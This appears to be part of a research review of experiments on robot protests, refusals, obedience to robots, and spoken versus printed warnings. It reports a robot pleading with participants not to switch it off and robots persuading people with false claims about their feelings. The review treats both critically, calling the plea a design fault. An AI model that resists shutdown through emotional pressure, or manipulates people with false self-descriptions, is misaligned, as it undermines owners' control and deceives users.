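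More than half of the people who read the robot's protest desisted, while nobody in the original control group did. This is good evidence that a protest can work without a voice, and it counts against the idea that people took the earlier protests seriously only because the robot spoke. The result also fits the justification hypothesis, but every protest included a reason, and the researchers acknowledged that they needed a condition in which the robot objected without giving one.

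In the written condition, a laptop replaced the robot's voice, but participants still shared a room with the robot, which had built a tower in front of them and knelt when they insisted. A chatbot has no body and no such history, so the 52% cannot be used to predict how many people would accept its objections.

In their 2021 review, Briggs and colleagues reported that roughly one-third to one-half of participants stopped early, whatever the robot's identity, shape or channel. Across the seven protest groups, 45 of 106 participants (42%) stopped early, which is within that range. But the rate in individual groups ranged from 21% to 62%, and nearly identical conditions produced rates of 50% in one experiment and 31% in another. Because the groups were small and their results varied so much, these experiments can show that protests work on some people but not which kind of protest works best.

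### Pleading not to be switched off

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*, gave participants a different decision. They told participants, mostly students, that the session was a test of a new algorithm for a Nao robot. Each participant spent about ten minutes with the robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. For half of them, the robot was sociable and joked, for example, that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. For the others, it was businesslike and only recorded their answers.

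The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that the data needed time to save and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For about half the participants in each group, the Nao responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that the light would not come back. As in the tower experiments, a hidden experimenter controlled the robot.

Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on (30%), compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it (2%). The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 42. This is stronger evidence than any single tower experiment provides, because the groups were larger and the researchers assigned people to them at random.

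The announcement only gave participants permission to switch the robot off, but news reports made the result sound more like defiance than it was. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* described the 13 as having "refused to comply". On a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), participants rated the announcement at 2.9 on average, so many were unsure whether they were supposed to switch the robot off. Three of the 14 people who left it on explained that they had a choice, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

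The sociable conversation did not significantly change how many people left the robot on. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) reported that about a quarter of the 21 people who heard the plea after a sociable conversation, or five or six people, left it on. The other seven or eight who left it on must therefore have been among the 22 who had a businesslike conversation first. If anything, the plea worked less often after the sociable conversation, which does not fit well with the view that more social cues make people more compliant.

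People who did switch the robot off waited an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. The delay was longest after a plea from the businesslike robot, averaging 14.4 seconds compared with 6.2 for the sociable one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the businesslike robot's emotional outburst confused people because it had shown no feelings before. People may therefore have hesitated as much from surprise as from sympathy. The plea made no clear difference to how long people with strongly negative attitudes towards robots hesitated.

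Popular Science reports that in a 2007 experiment, a talking, cat-like robot begged to stay on while a researcher made participants turn it off, and all of them eventually did. Horstmann and colleagues describe another experiment, in which a robot replaced the person who appeared to receive electric shocks in Stanley Milgram's obedience studies. Every participant went up to the maximum voltage, although they showed compassion for the robot. The robots and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but an experimenter's pressure may well be enough to cancel the effect of a robot's plea. An employee whose manager wants a job finished could face similar pressure.

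The switch-off experiment did not test a written plea or a screen character. It shows that adding a plea not to be switched off changes what people do, but not that the same plea would work better from a robot than from a laptop.

### The wording of a refusal

The tower and switch-off experiments used fixed scripts, so they don't show whether different words would have worked better. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) first reported the video experiment in which a player asked a robot for a hint or asked it to look in someone's wallet, and the robot either mildly questioned or rebuked the player. How serious viewers rated the request, and whether they thought the robot could permissibly obey it, depended on the request and not on the robot's reply.

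The ratings of tone need some caution because viewers had already rated the robot at about 60 for both politeness and directness, on a scale where 50 meant the right amount, after a video in which it only taught the game. People may accept more bluntness from a robot they already find slightly too polite than from other robots.

A reply that avoids saying no can do more harm than a refusal. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, give the example of a robot that hears "I'd like you to punch the student" and asks whether the person means Alice or Bob. The question implies that the robot would punch one of them. In earlier studies, people who watched such exchanges became more likely to think the robot would find the act permissible, and judged the act more permissible themselves. A voice assistant that mishears a dangerous request and asks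 the user to repeat it might give the same impression.

Jackson and Williams proposed that the robot should simulate each meaning of an ambiguous order before it replies. If no meaning is both permissible and feasible, the robot explains why it can't carry out any of them. If exactly one is, the robot says that it assumes this meaning and goes ahead. If several are, it asks the person to choose only among those.

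In *We Don't Ask Such Things* (2026), Mott, Smith and colleagues tested whether robots should soften criticism in the ways people do. They repeated a 2024 experiment online with 200 people; the original had 31 students at an engineering university watch a robot in person. Each viewer saw four videos of about ten seconds. In the videos, a person asked the robot to tamper with payment codes, help them cheat, join in bullying or play a prank while a teammate was out of the room. The robot objected in one of four styles, which viewers rated from 1 to 7.

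| Style of objection | Harshness | Likely effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and unambiguous | 3.83 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal, with apologies and appeals to rules | 2.25 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Informal and familiar, as if to a friend | 3.18 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Hints and generalizations | 3.13 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

Viewers preferred the two direct styles. The formal one was a good compromise because they thought it was about as likely to work as the blunt one but much less harsh. One viewer complained that the robot sometimes did not give "a yes or no", which is a problem if the user needs to know whether the robot will act.

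Mott and colleagues recommend that robots always speak directly but become blunter as the offence gets worse. Their results support the first recommendation better than the second. If the best style depended on the offence, the ratings should have shown an interaction between the two. Effectiveness ratings in the 2024 experiment did, but the data from the larger online study were about eight times as likely without an interaction as with one. Formal politeness had the highest average rating for appropriateness, and the online results give little reason to abandon it for serious offences.

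People preferred direct language both in person and on video. This suggests that being in the same room as the robot does not reverse how people rank the styles, although the two studies also differed in their participants and in how many exchanges each person saw. Viewers also had questions that no choice of words could settle: whether the robot had authority over the team, whether it would report the request to a supervisor and whether the person had made such requests before.

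All these results come from people rating refusals that someone else received. A person who wanted the payment codes might find the formal refusal just as appropriate and still look for another way to get them.

### Distress and safety reasons

A participant who spares a tower because the robot is sobbing may be responding differently from someone who accepts a warning that two cleaning products are dangerous together. Someone who believes the warning has a reason to keep the products apart whichever device gave it, even after the device has gone, while someone who pities a robot has no further reason to spare the tower once the robot has left the room. The tower experiments could not distinguish pity from belief because they ended without giving participants a chance to knock the tower over themselves.

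Participants' explanations suggest that many, but not all, gave in out of pity. In the switch-off experiment, eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. Some gave more than one reason. In the comparison of speech and writing, six people explained why they had spared the tower after a spoken protest, and four of them cited the robot's emotional display. After a written protest, ten of 11 cited the robot's reluctance, and one mentioned its crying posture. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p is about 0.03), but it comes from only 17 people and relies on categories the researchers devised themselves. It is weak evidence that a voice may change people's reasons for giving in, even if it doesn't change how many do.

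The robots expressed reluctance but never mentioned any danger to people, so no participant could have stopped because of one. The robot in the tower experiment at least gave a reason that was true within the experiment, since participants had watched a robot finish the tower. The Nao in the switch-off experiment appealed to a fear it does not have. By the standards of trust calibration, people who gave in to its plea acted on a false message, and the experiment did not test a true one for comparison.

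Christoph Bartneck, who ran the 2007 switch-off experiment, told Popular Science that today's robots "do not care" and have no intelligence that would justify leaving them on. From his point of view, a plea that stops people from switching a robot off is a design fault, because the owner of a malfunctioning robot needs to be able to turn it off without a struggle. Briggs and Scheutz hoped that robots' protests could discourage unethical orders, but they also warned that displays of distress can upset people, encourage one-sided attachments and lead users to put a machine's apparent interests above those of people or animals.

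*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) does include refusals for safety reasons. Participants rated written scenarios, including one in which a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. In an empathic refusal, the robot says it is worried about harm to itself or others. In a constructive one, it says it can't lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly. Participants rated constructive refusals as the safest and most trustworthy, and empathic ones as the most empathic. However, the constructive refusal also solved the supervisor's problem, so its higher ratings for safety and trust may be due more to the offer of a dolly than to the absence of emotion.

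Kuzmenko and Shvai used these ratings to set how trust rises and falls in a simulation, and found that refusals with explanations help to sustain trust. Their formula for trust contains a separate term for explanations, so this finding partly reflects what they built in and isn't new evidence about how people behave.

An experiment could separate the effects of distress and reasons by having the robot calmly give a reason, show distress without a reason, do both, or object with neither. Briggs and Scheutz suggested a related comparison of emotional protests with matter-of-fact ones, such as saying that destroying another agent's property is unethical. They also asked how people would respond to an unjustified protest. In the tower task, a robot could claim to have built a tower that the participant had watched someone else build. If as many people gave in to that claim as to a true one, the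 protest would persuade people without helping them judge whether the robot was right. The experimenter could then take the robot away and leave the participant alone with the tower.

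## Laboratory comparisons of robots, screen characters and text

The tower experiments were too small to show whether a robot's body changes how many people give in to its protests. Researchers have run many other experiments comparing robots, screen characters and, less often, text, but with requests, advice and orders instead of protests. Reviewers of this work disagree about whether a physical robot has any advantage.

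### Pooled evidence on physical presence

Li's survey of 33 experiments gives the most support to physically present robots. Besides being more persuasive, they received better ratings than robots on a screen, and people performed tasks better with them than with the same robots on video. But counting only the direction of each effect gives a trivial advantage the same weight as a large one. If presence raised compliance from 50% to 52% in every experiment, and every experiment was big enough to detect the difference, all 33 would count in favor of presence.

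*Physically Present or Virtually Represented* (2025), a preprint meta-analysis, covers 30 studies with 1,944 participants. Its average effect, based on 25 results, was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.16. The preprint labels this figure r², but the interval includes negative values and a square cannot be negative, so the figure is presumably an ordinary correlation, where 0 means that the robot's form made no difference. If half of all participants accepted the robot and half met it in person, a correlation of 0.07 would mean a gap in acceptance of 7 percentage points between those who met it in person and those who did not. At the top of the interval, the gap would be 16 points. The data are therefore evidence against a large average advantage, but they do not rule out a modest one.

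That analysis measured acceptance of the robot, including attitudes, trust, enjoyment, anxiety and use, rather than compliance with a safety message.

Results also varied between studies more than chance would explain. The preprint rates this variation as moderate to high, and its analysis did not trace it to the type of display, the setting, the person's role or the kind of measure. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, had the same difficulty when they pooled studies of how people perceive robots. For social presence, the average correlation was −0.12 (interval −0.41 to 0.16), and chance could not explain about 79% of the variation between studies. The physical robot may therefore have had a clear advantage in some studies and none in others.

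Esterwood and colleagues concluded that robots on screens and in virtual reality are viable substitutes for physical ones in research. Their social presence result came from nine studies with 376 people, too few to show that the three forms are equivalent. For screens alone, the correlation was −0.25, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.04, so a sizeable difference is still possible. The result still weakens the social presence explanation of Li's findings, because these studies do not establish that a robot in the room creates a stronger sense of social presence.

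Ratings may also miss effects that objective measures detect. Esterwood and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis in which physical robots did better on objective measures but not on questionnaires. The five studies in their own meta-analysis that measured engagement objectively did not confirm this, but the interval was again very wide (−0.61 to 0.26). Because the pooled averages are so uncertain, the experiments that recorded what people did are worth examining individually.

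### Persuasion, liking and memory

In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. They greeted and cooperated with it in both conditions, but were more likely to comply with an unusual request when it was physically present. Haring and colleagues (2021) cite this result in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* as a reason to expect more obedience to robots that are physically present. Presence apparently mattered most when people had a reason to hesitate. But a sensible person might also question an unusual request, so the extra compliance is not obviously an improvement.

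Other results point the opposite way. *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (Powers, Kiesler and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment by Yamato and colleagues in which a rabbit on a screen or a small rabbit robot recommended names for colours. People felt closer to the robot, but the rabbit on the screen influenced their choices more.

Powers and colleagues then ran their own, larger comparison, in which 113 people discussed exercise, diet and flossing for 10 to 15 minutes with a robot called Nursebot or a screen character modelled on it. The character appeared on a monitor or life-size on a projection screen, and the robot appeared on live video or stood in the room. In every condition the machine spoke and the person typed. The machine also asked some awkward questions, such as whether the person had ever said something to hurt someone's feelings.

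| Form | Trustworthiness rating | Words disclosed about own bad behaviour | Activities recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character on a monitor | 3.64 | 28.6 | 2.5 (both characters) |
| Character on a large screen | 3.89 | 22.6 | 2.5 (both characters) |
| Robot on live video | 4.04 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| Robot in the room | 4.33 | 15.7 | 1.4 |

People thought best of the robot in the room and found its advice the most helpful, but they did not clearly act on that advice more often. Afterwards, the experimenter offered everyone a bowl of sweets and health bars, and the calories people ate did not differ between the conditions. Those who met the robot in person expressed somewhat stronger intentions to exercise, floss and eat salads than those who saw it on video, but the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.08). Measuring only trust would have made the robot seem much more influential.

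The memory result could matter for warnings, because people who forget an instruction can't follow it later. But it comes from one open question about how to keep the mind active, and a multiple-choice test found no difference. Some participants, especially in the group with the robot in the room, were not fluent in English and struggled with the synthetic speech. The researchers adjusted for how well people said they had understood, but this may not have completely removed the problem.

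A face on a screen may similarly reduce how much people remember. Powers and colleagues cite an experiment by Berry and colleagues that compared GRETA, an animated character, with the same agent using only voice or only text. People rated GRETA as more likable and more helpful, but they remembered the least of its message. Powers and colleagues suggest that the face may have been distracting. The experiment is one of the few such comparisons to include plain text, and its result agrees with Corston and Colman's finding that people recalled less of a health warning from video than from print or audio.

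A robot's physical presence can also help people learn. In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, 100 people solved puzzles. One group received no advice and another received random advice from a robot. The other three received personalised advice from a voice alone, a robot on video or a robot in the room. People learned more with the robot in the room. They could use each piece of advice on the puzzle in front of them, whereas the Nursebot's listeners had to recall a passing remark after the conversation. A robot in the room may therefore be better at getting people to act immediately than at giving them facts to remember.

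The tutoring experiment also included a robot that deliberately gave random advice, a rare feature in these studies. But neither a voice alone nor a filmed robot gave random advice, so the researchers could not test whether presence makes people follow bad advice as readily as good advice.

### Orders to keep working

None of those requests demanded much. Researchers at the University of Manitoba tested whether people would obey a robot when they would rather stop. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), the researchers' own account, describes how participants spent up to 80 minutes at a computer changing the endings of file names from .jpg to .png, supposedly to produce data for a machine learning system. The researchers told participants three times, twice aloud and once in writing, that they could leave whenever they felt they had done enough. When someone tried to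 stop, the experimenter pressed them to continue.

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) found in *Placing robots in positions of authority* that people obeyed a human experimenter more than a robot. According to Vice's *A robot made me do it*, a 27-year-old man in a lab coat kept 86% of participants working, while a knee-high humanoid robot with a high-pitched voice kept 46% working. A passage from the paper quoted in UM Today, the university's news site, shows that some participants argued with the robot or tried to avoid the work before obeying it, so verbal objections did not reliably predict whether people would refuse.

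Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, extended this work to a remote-controlled robot and to robots with different bodies. About half of the participants continued at a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed, and suggested that its perceived authority may matter more.

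Haring and colleagues measured how long people would obey. Their participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles and could move on to a test whenever they felt ready. A coach urged them to keep practising the first four times they tried to move on, and the fifth attempt ended the session. The coach was a woman, a Nao robot, or a disc-shaped Roomba vacuum cleaner disguised with a printed shell and a camera. In the first study, half of the 60 civilians had the coach beside them and the other half saw the coach on live video. A second study with 91 US Air Force cadets added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall, and put every coach in the room. The robots responded automatically, with no hidden operator.

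| Coach | Minutes of extra practice, civilians | Minutes of extra practice, cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Nao | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| Baxter | not tested | 7.8 |

Participants practiced more than twice as much for the human coach as for any robot. Results did not differ reliably between the robots, even though one looked like a small person and another like a household appliance. Baxter's size did not help either, and cadets were no more obedient to robots than civilians were.

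Physical presence had a borderline effect. Civilians practised for an average of 15.6 minutes with a coach in the room and 11.7 with one on video (p = 0.054), a difference of about four minutes, with an interval from roughly zero to eight. The difference became just significant after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised before first trying to stop (p = 0.047), but presence had no significant effect on the number of images people examined. These averages include the human coach, so they do not show how much presence helps a robot.

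The researchers excluded seven civilians who did not finish within the hour. People who obeyed the coach longer were more likely to run out of time, so the exclusions may have lowered the averages, perhaps most for the coaches whom people obeyed longest.

Participants also had little reason to think they needed the extra practice. Every 25 images, the screen displayed an invented score slightly above the pass mark, and the coach acknowledged in its last two prompts that their performance was already adequate or sufficient. No test followed the practice. The studies therefore come closer to measuring how often people accept mistaken instructions than how often they accept correct ones.

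A person's advantage over a robot may depend on feelings of obligation. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies comparing how people treat other people and machines of matched ability. People behaved less generously and less morally toward machines, for example by sharing less money with them. However, they were about as willing to take risks on a machine, or rely on it under uncertainty, as on a person. A robot that offers useful information may therefore not be at a disadvantage.

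### Authority, height and voice

Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto found in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021) that giving a robot a senior role made its messages less effective. They distinguished formal authority, which comes from a role, from real authority, which in their experiment meant control over monetary rewards and penalties. The robot was Pepper, a humanoid with a face and arms. People answered memory questions and puzzles, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

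Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that Pepper's influence was around 60% when Saunderson introduced it as a helper. When Pepper ran the session as the experimenter, its influence was around 45% for women and 25% for men. Saunderson argues that people obey an authority only if they consider it legitimate, and that few participants felt they shared an identity or a history with Pepper. The 32 participants were divided by role and sex into groups averaging eight people, so the difference between men and women could easily be due to chance.

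The two conditions also differed in whether a human endorsed the robot. A human in charge vouched for the helper, while the robot experimenter greeted people alone, and many looked around for a human. *Authoritative Robots* argues that robots in such experiments usually get their authority from a human, such as the experimenter who introduces them. If so, Pepper may have lost influence because nobody had endorsed it rather than because it was in charge.

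In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg and Wagner (2025) review several other experiments on authority, which gave mixed results. In one, people complied more with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter. In another, people who worked with both a human and a robot were influenced more by whichever had authority. In a third, people were less likely to comply with punishments when a robot administered them. People may accept a robot's right to direct a task more readily than its right to penalise them.

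A robot's size can also affect whether people comply with a written message. *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 students who had finished a laboratory task and were waiting for their course credit. While they waited, a wheeled service table drove in carrying a tablet with a written invitation to answer 300 questions voluntarily. The table was 95 cm tall for half the students and 132 cm tall for the others. The robot had no face and made no sound, and a hidden researcher steered it.

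Students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short robot and 80.6 for the tall one. A gap of 52 questions would be a large effect, but the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.05, with an interval from about zero to 105). Almost as many students picked up the tablet from the tall robot (15 of 22) as from the short one (17 of 22), so any effect was mostly on how long they kept going. They also reported more discomfort with the tall robot. Faber and colleagues suggest that people comply with a robotic object because it seems pleasant, but with a tall person because that person seems powerful. The tablet showed everyone the same text, so if the result holds, the device that displays a written message can change what people do.

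There is less evidence about the sound of a robot's voice. Haring and colleagues gave the Nao and the Roomba the same synthetic voice, and suggest that this may have made the two robots seem to have similar minds despite their different bodies. They propose testing a coach with a voice but no visible form. They also propose a session with no coach, to show how long people practise without urging.

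In the experiments that McClurg and Wagner review, a playful tone and a factual one were equally persuasive, although people complied more when a robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. Emotional language worked better than logical language. In an earlier experiment by Saunderson, as Popular Science describes it, a robot that said it would be happy or sad about a person's choice was more persuasive than one that claimed it could count perfectly. Participants knew that the robot did not have those feelings. These comparisons change the words as well as the sound, so they can't isolate the effect of the voice. They suggest that a robot can gain influence by making false claims about itself, as the Nao did when it begged people not to switch it off.

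### Why the survey and the obedience experiments seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement between Li and the obedience experiments can be explained if being in the room helps somewhat and looking human does not. Li found an advantage for robots in the room but no difference between filmed robots and animated characters. The obedience experiments mostly compared robots with different bodies and also found no difference. The one direct test of presence, by Haring and colleagues, gave a borderline result in the same direction as Li's.

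The requests also differed in how much effort they took. An unusual request takes a moment to carry out, so the awkwardness of refusing a robot face to face may be enough to make someone comply. Renaming files for 80 minutes is a much greater burden, and it grows while the awkwardness probably fades. A person who would do a small favour for a robot in the room but not for one on a screen might quit on either after half an hour of tedious work.

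The laboratory's authority may have hidden other differences. In the obedience experiments, every robot acted on behalf of a university laboratory that was paying participants or giving them credit. If people continued because they thought the researchers wanted the data, that reason applied whatever the robot looked like. A robot that approaches a stranger in a shop has no such backing, so its appearance might matter more.

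Small samples could also produce the same pattern. With 30 people in each presence group, Haring and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about five and a half minutes or more, which is over half of the total time people gave the robots. They would usually have missed a smaller but still useful advantage. Even when many small experiments each report "no effect", a survey of the directions of their results can show a consistent tendency, although it can mislead if researchers tend to publish the experiments that favour robots.

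### When the message opposes what people want

To accept a refusal, and many warnings, people have to give up something they want. The obedience experiments are closer to this than the experiments on colour names or healthy snacks, because the participants had already said they wanted to stop. The obedience results suggest that designers should not expect much from giving an assistant a humanlike body. A robot in the room might hold people back a little longer than one on a screen, but the gain would probably be small compared with the gap between any robot and a person.

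The obedience rates in these experiments do not apply directly to an AI's warnings and refusals. Participants who obeyed the robot had to keep working, whereas someone who heeds a warning against mixing two cleaning products only has to leave a bottle closed, so far more than 46% of people might do it. A refusal takes effect without the user's obedience. Users can respond by trying to override it or going elsewhere, and the file-renaming and radar tasks gave participants no comparable options.

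Saunderson and Nejat's result gives some reason to phrase a refusal as help from a colleague instead of an order from a superior. A household assistant also has little basis for claiming authority, because the user owns it. But the study's participants had no stake in their first answers beyond getting them right. Someone who has asked for a dangerous recipe may want the recipe itself, and a friendly tone may not change that.

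McClurg and Wagner's own experiment suggests that signals do little to stop a determined person. They asked 150 men to play a school shooter in virtual reality, and most of them faced a robot designed to interfere. When the robot drove into the participant's path, adding a siren and flashing lights did not significantly reduce the number of victims (p = 0.39), but adding smoke did (p = 0.003). The smoke blocked the participant's view, so it did not depend on persuading him. The experiment does not test a spoken refusal, because a siren gives no reasons and the participants were following instructions in a simulation.

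## Experiments on spoken and printed warnings

The people who heard McClurg and Wagner's siren had a task that required them to keep going. Most people who receive a warning would rather avoid the harm, but they still often ignore the warning. Researchers who study safety signs and product labels have long tried to explain why, and since the early 1990s they have compared printed warnings with spoken ones. Most of the voices were recorded, so these experiments show what sound adds to a warning when listeners can't reply.

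### Where a warning can fail

Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, describe a stage model, the communication-human information processing model (C-HIP). A source, such as a manufacturer, sends a warning through a channel, such as a label or a loudspeaker. Before acting on the warning, a person has to notice it, understand it, believe it and find complying worth the effort. *Eye movements and brain oscillations to symbolic safety signs with different comprehensibility* describes each stage as a bottleneck that can block the later ones. The model resembles the formula in Chaiken's thesis, which multiplies reception by yielding, but it has more terms.

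Getting more people to notice a warning raises compliance less when few of those who notice it would comply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50% of people notice a printed warning. Of those, 95% understand it, 90% of those who understand it believe it, and 60% of those who believe it think complying is worth the trouble. The share who comply is 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 26%. If a voice raises the share who notice to 95% and changes nothing else, compliance rises to 49%, a gain of 23 percentage points. If complying is so inconvenient that only 20% of those who believe the warning find it worthwhile, the same voice raises compliance from 8.6% to 16.2%, a gain of about 8 points.

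Voice has its clearest advantage in getting a warning noticed, because people can hear it whichever way they are facing. Wogalter and colleagues suggest using sound when there is a lot to look at and the message is short and simple. They also suggest using it to direct people to a more detailed written warning.

Voice can also make a warning easier to understand, but mainly compared with other sounds. People already know what "stop" means but have to learn what a beep means. However, according to Wogalter and colleagues, a complete warning has a signal word such as "danger", a description of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it and an instruction for avoiding it. For the cleaning products, that might be "Danger: these two make a toxic gas that can injure your lungs, so keep the bottles apart." *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* describes US road-safety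 guidelines that recommend limiting spoken warnings to one word or a short phrase. The drivers in that experiment heard only "Left", "Right" or "Look". Such short warnings save time by leaving out the reason, which a person would need to judge whether the warning is right.

At the belief stage, a voice can sound more or less urgent depending on its pitch, speed and repetition. This urgency isn't evidence of a hazard, because a system can sound just as urgent about one that doesn't exist.

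Effort is the barrier to compliance that voice can do least to reduce, because reading a warning aloud does not bring the safer option any closer. *IE 2001 Product Recall* (2017), which deals with recall notices, describes a sign saying that a door was broken and could injure people who used it. The sign had almost no effect unless another door was a few feet away. Similarly, signs about eye injuries in racquetball persuaded more players to wear goggles only when goggles were available right beside the courts.

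### Masks, gloves and a slippery floor

In *Behavioural compliance to voice and print warnings*, Wogalter and Young (1991) warned participants in a chemistry task to wear a mask and gloves, and observed whether they complied. Some participants read the warning, some heard it and some did both. More people complied when they both read and heard the warning than when they only read it. Compliance among those who only heard it fell in between and did not differ reliably from that of either other group.

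The experiment therefore supports adding a voice to a printed warning, but not replacing print with voice, as a speech model with no screen does. People in the combined group also received the warning twice, so repetition could explain some of their extra compliance. A group that read the warning in two places would have helped to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of voice.

Another possible explanation is that participants associated the spoken warning with the person running the session and put on a mask to please that person, much as participants in the obedience experiments kept working for a university laboratory. Wogalter and Young used a tape in their second experiment to remove this influence. They then tested warnings about a slippery floor in a shopping mall, where passers-by had no researcher to please, and the results agreed with those from the laboratory. Of the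 three experiments, the mall test is the closest to a robot admonishing people in public.

Other work supports adding voice. Wogalter and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Wogalter and others in which compliance was much higher with a voice warning than without one. Conzola and Wogalter (1999) studied spoken and printed messages as supplements to a product manual, so there too the voice was added to written instructions that people could reread.

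### A person on video who follows the warning

A voice may add little when something else already draws attention to the warning. *Effects of a Video Warning Sign and Social Modeling on Behavioral Compliance* (Racicot and Wogalter, 1995) showed people one of three videos: a warning sign, the sign with a role model, or the sign with a role model and a spoken warning. People who saw the role model complied more than those who saw only the sign, but adding the voice did not increase compliance further.

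The role model may have made the voice redundant by attracting attention and showing people what to do. If nearly everyone who saw the role model complied, there was also little room for the voice to increase compliance. The experiment did not test the sign and voice without the role model, so it can't show whether adding only the voice would have helped.

In a second experiment, Racicot and Wogalter found that a delay of several days between the video and the task did not make the video less effective. This is more encouraging than Corston and Colman's result for recall of a video warning. Remembering to put on protective equipment is easier than recalling the details of a message, especially after watching someone put it on. People who thought the equipment was more important were also more likely to use it.

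The results suggest that a screen character or a robot might be more useful for demonstrating a precaution than for talking about one. However, the advantage of demonstrating might not transfer from people to machines, because a person who puts on a mask shows that they think the fumes could hurt them, and a robot isn't at risk from breathing them.

### Drivers who hear a false alarm

All the warnings in those experiments were meant to be obeyed, but *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) included false ones. Eighty people drove on a simulated motorway for about half an hour. Each received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind, but no vehicle appeared after one of them. Half the drivers heard a recorded male voice telling them in Swedish to make way, and the other half saw the same words in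 the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel.

The researchers measured how long each driver delayed the emergency vehicle. The average delay was 3.37 seconds for drivers who heard the alert and 5.41 seconds for those who read it (p = 0.02), a difference of 2.0 seconds (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 3.8). This is good evidence that people whose eyes are busy respond faster to speech than to text, because the two alerts used the same wording and the researchers had matched them for urgency, credibility and clarity in pilot tests. An earlier experiment by the same group found no clear difference between a voice and a dashboard sign, but the voice asked drivers to give way while the sign only told them to drive with caution.

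An early false alarm had a larger effect than the choice of voice or text. Half the drivers received the false alert first, and half received it second.

| Order of alerts | Delay at first real vehicle | Delay at second real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 1.58 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| False, true, true | 8.45 seconds | 3.95 seconds |

Drivers whose first alert was false held up the first real vehicle for almost 7 seconds longer than the others did, more than three times the average benefit of using a voice. Boredom may have contributed, because they met that vehicle eight minutes later in a monotonous drive than the others did. But boredom is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the other group met its second real vehicle even later and held it up for only 3.6 seconds. By the third alert, when everyone had received one true and one false alert, the order of those two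 alerts no longer made a clear difference.

Weibull and colleagues found no evidence that false alarms did more harm in one channel than in the other (p = 0.37), although a study of this size could easily miss such a difference. They also point out that the C-HIP model doesn't account for false alarms, because it assumes the threat is real. By its standards, a warning succeeds if it gets someone to act, even when there was no reason to. Their own measure is similarly limited, because a driver can't delay an ambulance that never comes. The delays therefore don't show whether people were also quicker to obey false alerts when they heard them.

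### Medical disclaimers from a voice assistant

The experiments so far tested warnings about something in the surroundings, but an assistant may also have to warn people about its own answers. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) tested a spoken disclaimer with 32 people. Each person read out four medical questions, one to each of four simulated voice assistants operated by a researcher. All the answers were potentially harmful. For example, someone who said they were taking a blood thinner was told about aspirin and similar painkillers.

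Half the assistant's answers ended with a disclaimer that the information was no substitute for a doctor's advice. Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with the disclaimer (30%) and in 4 of the 64 without it (6%). In 54 of all 128 trials (42%), they said they would do what the assistant had suggested.

The disclaimer lacked most of what Wogalter and colleagues recommend. It had no signal word and named no specific hazard or injury. A fuller warning would have said that aspirin can cause dangerous bleeding in someone on a blood thinner and told the person to ask a pharmacist before taking any. An assistant can give that warning only if it recognises the interaction, and if it does, it should not suggest aspirin at all.

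The assistants also repeated each question before answering, either accurately or in garbled form. Participants said they would follow the advice in 33 of the 64 trials with an accurate repetition and 21 of the 64 with a garbled one. Bickmore and colleagues reported this difference as significant (p = 0.04), but their test statistic corresponds to a two-sided p of about 0.08. If the effect is real, the garbled repetitions acted as an accidental warning that something had gone wrong, and the accurate ones made harmful advice more convincing because people took being heard correctly as a sign that the answer was correct.

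In interviews, some participants thought the disclaimer made the assistant more credible, while others thought the company was protecting itself. Several complained that it made a spoken answer longer and harder to follow, and some said they would stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time. The experiment had no written version, so it can't show whether people would have minded the disclaimer less on a screen, where they could skip it.

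### Permission requests and privacy notices

Voice assistants also have to tell people what will happen to their data. Unlike a warning, a permission request is meant to get the person to say yes. But it also describes a risk, and someone who takes that risk seriously may say no.

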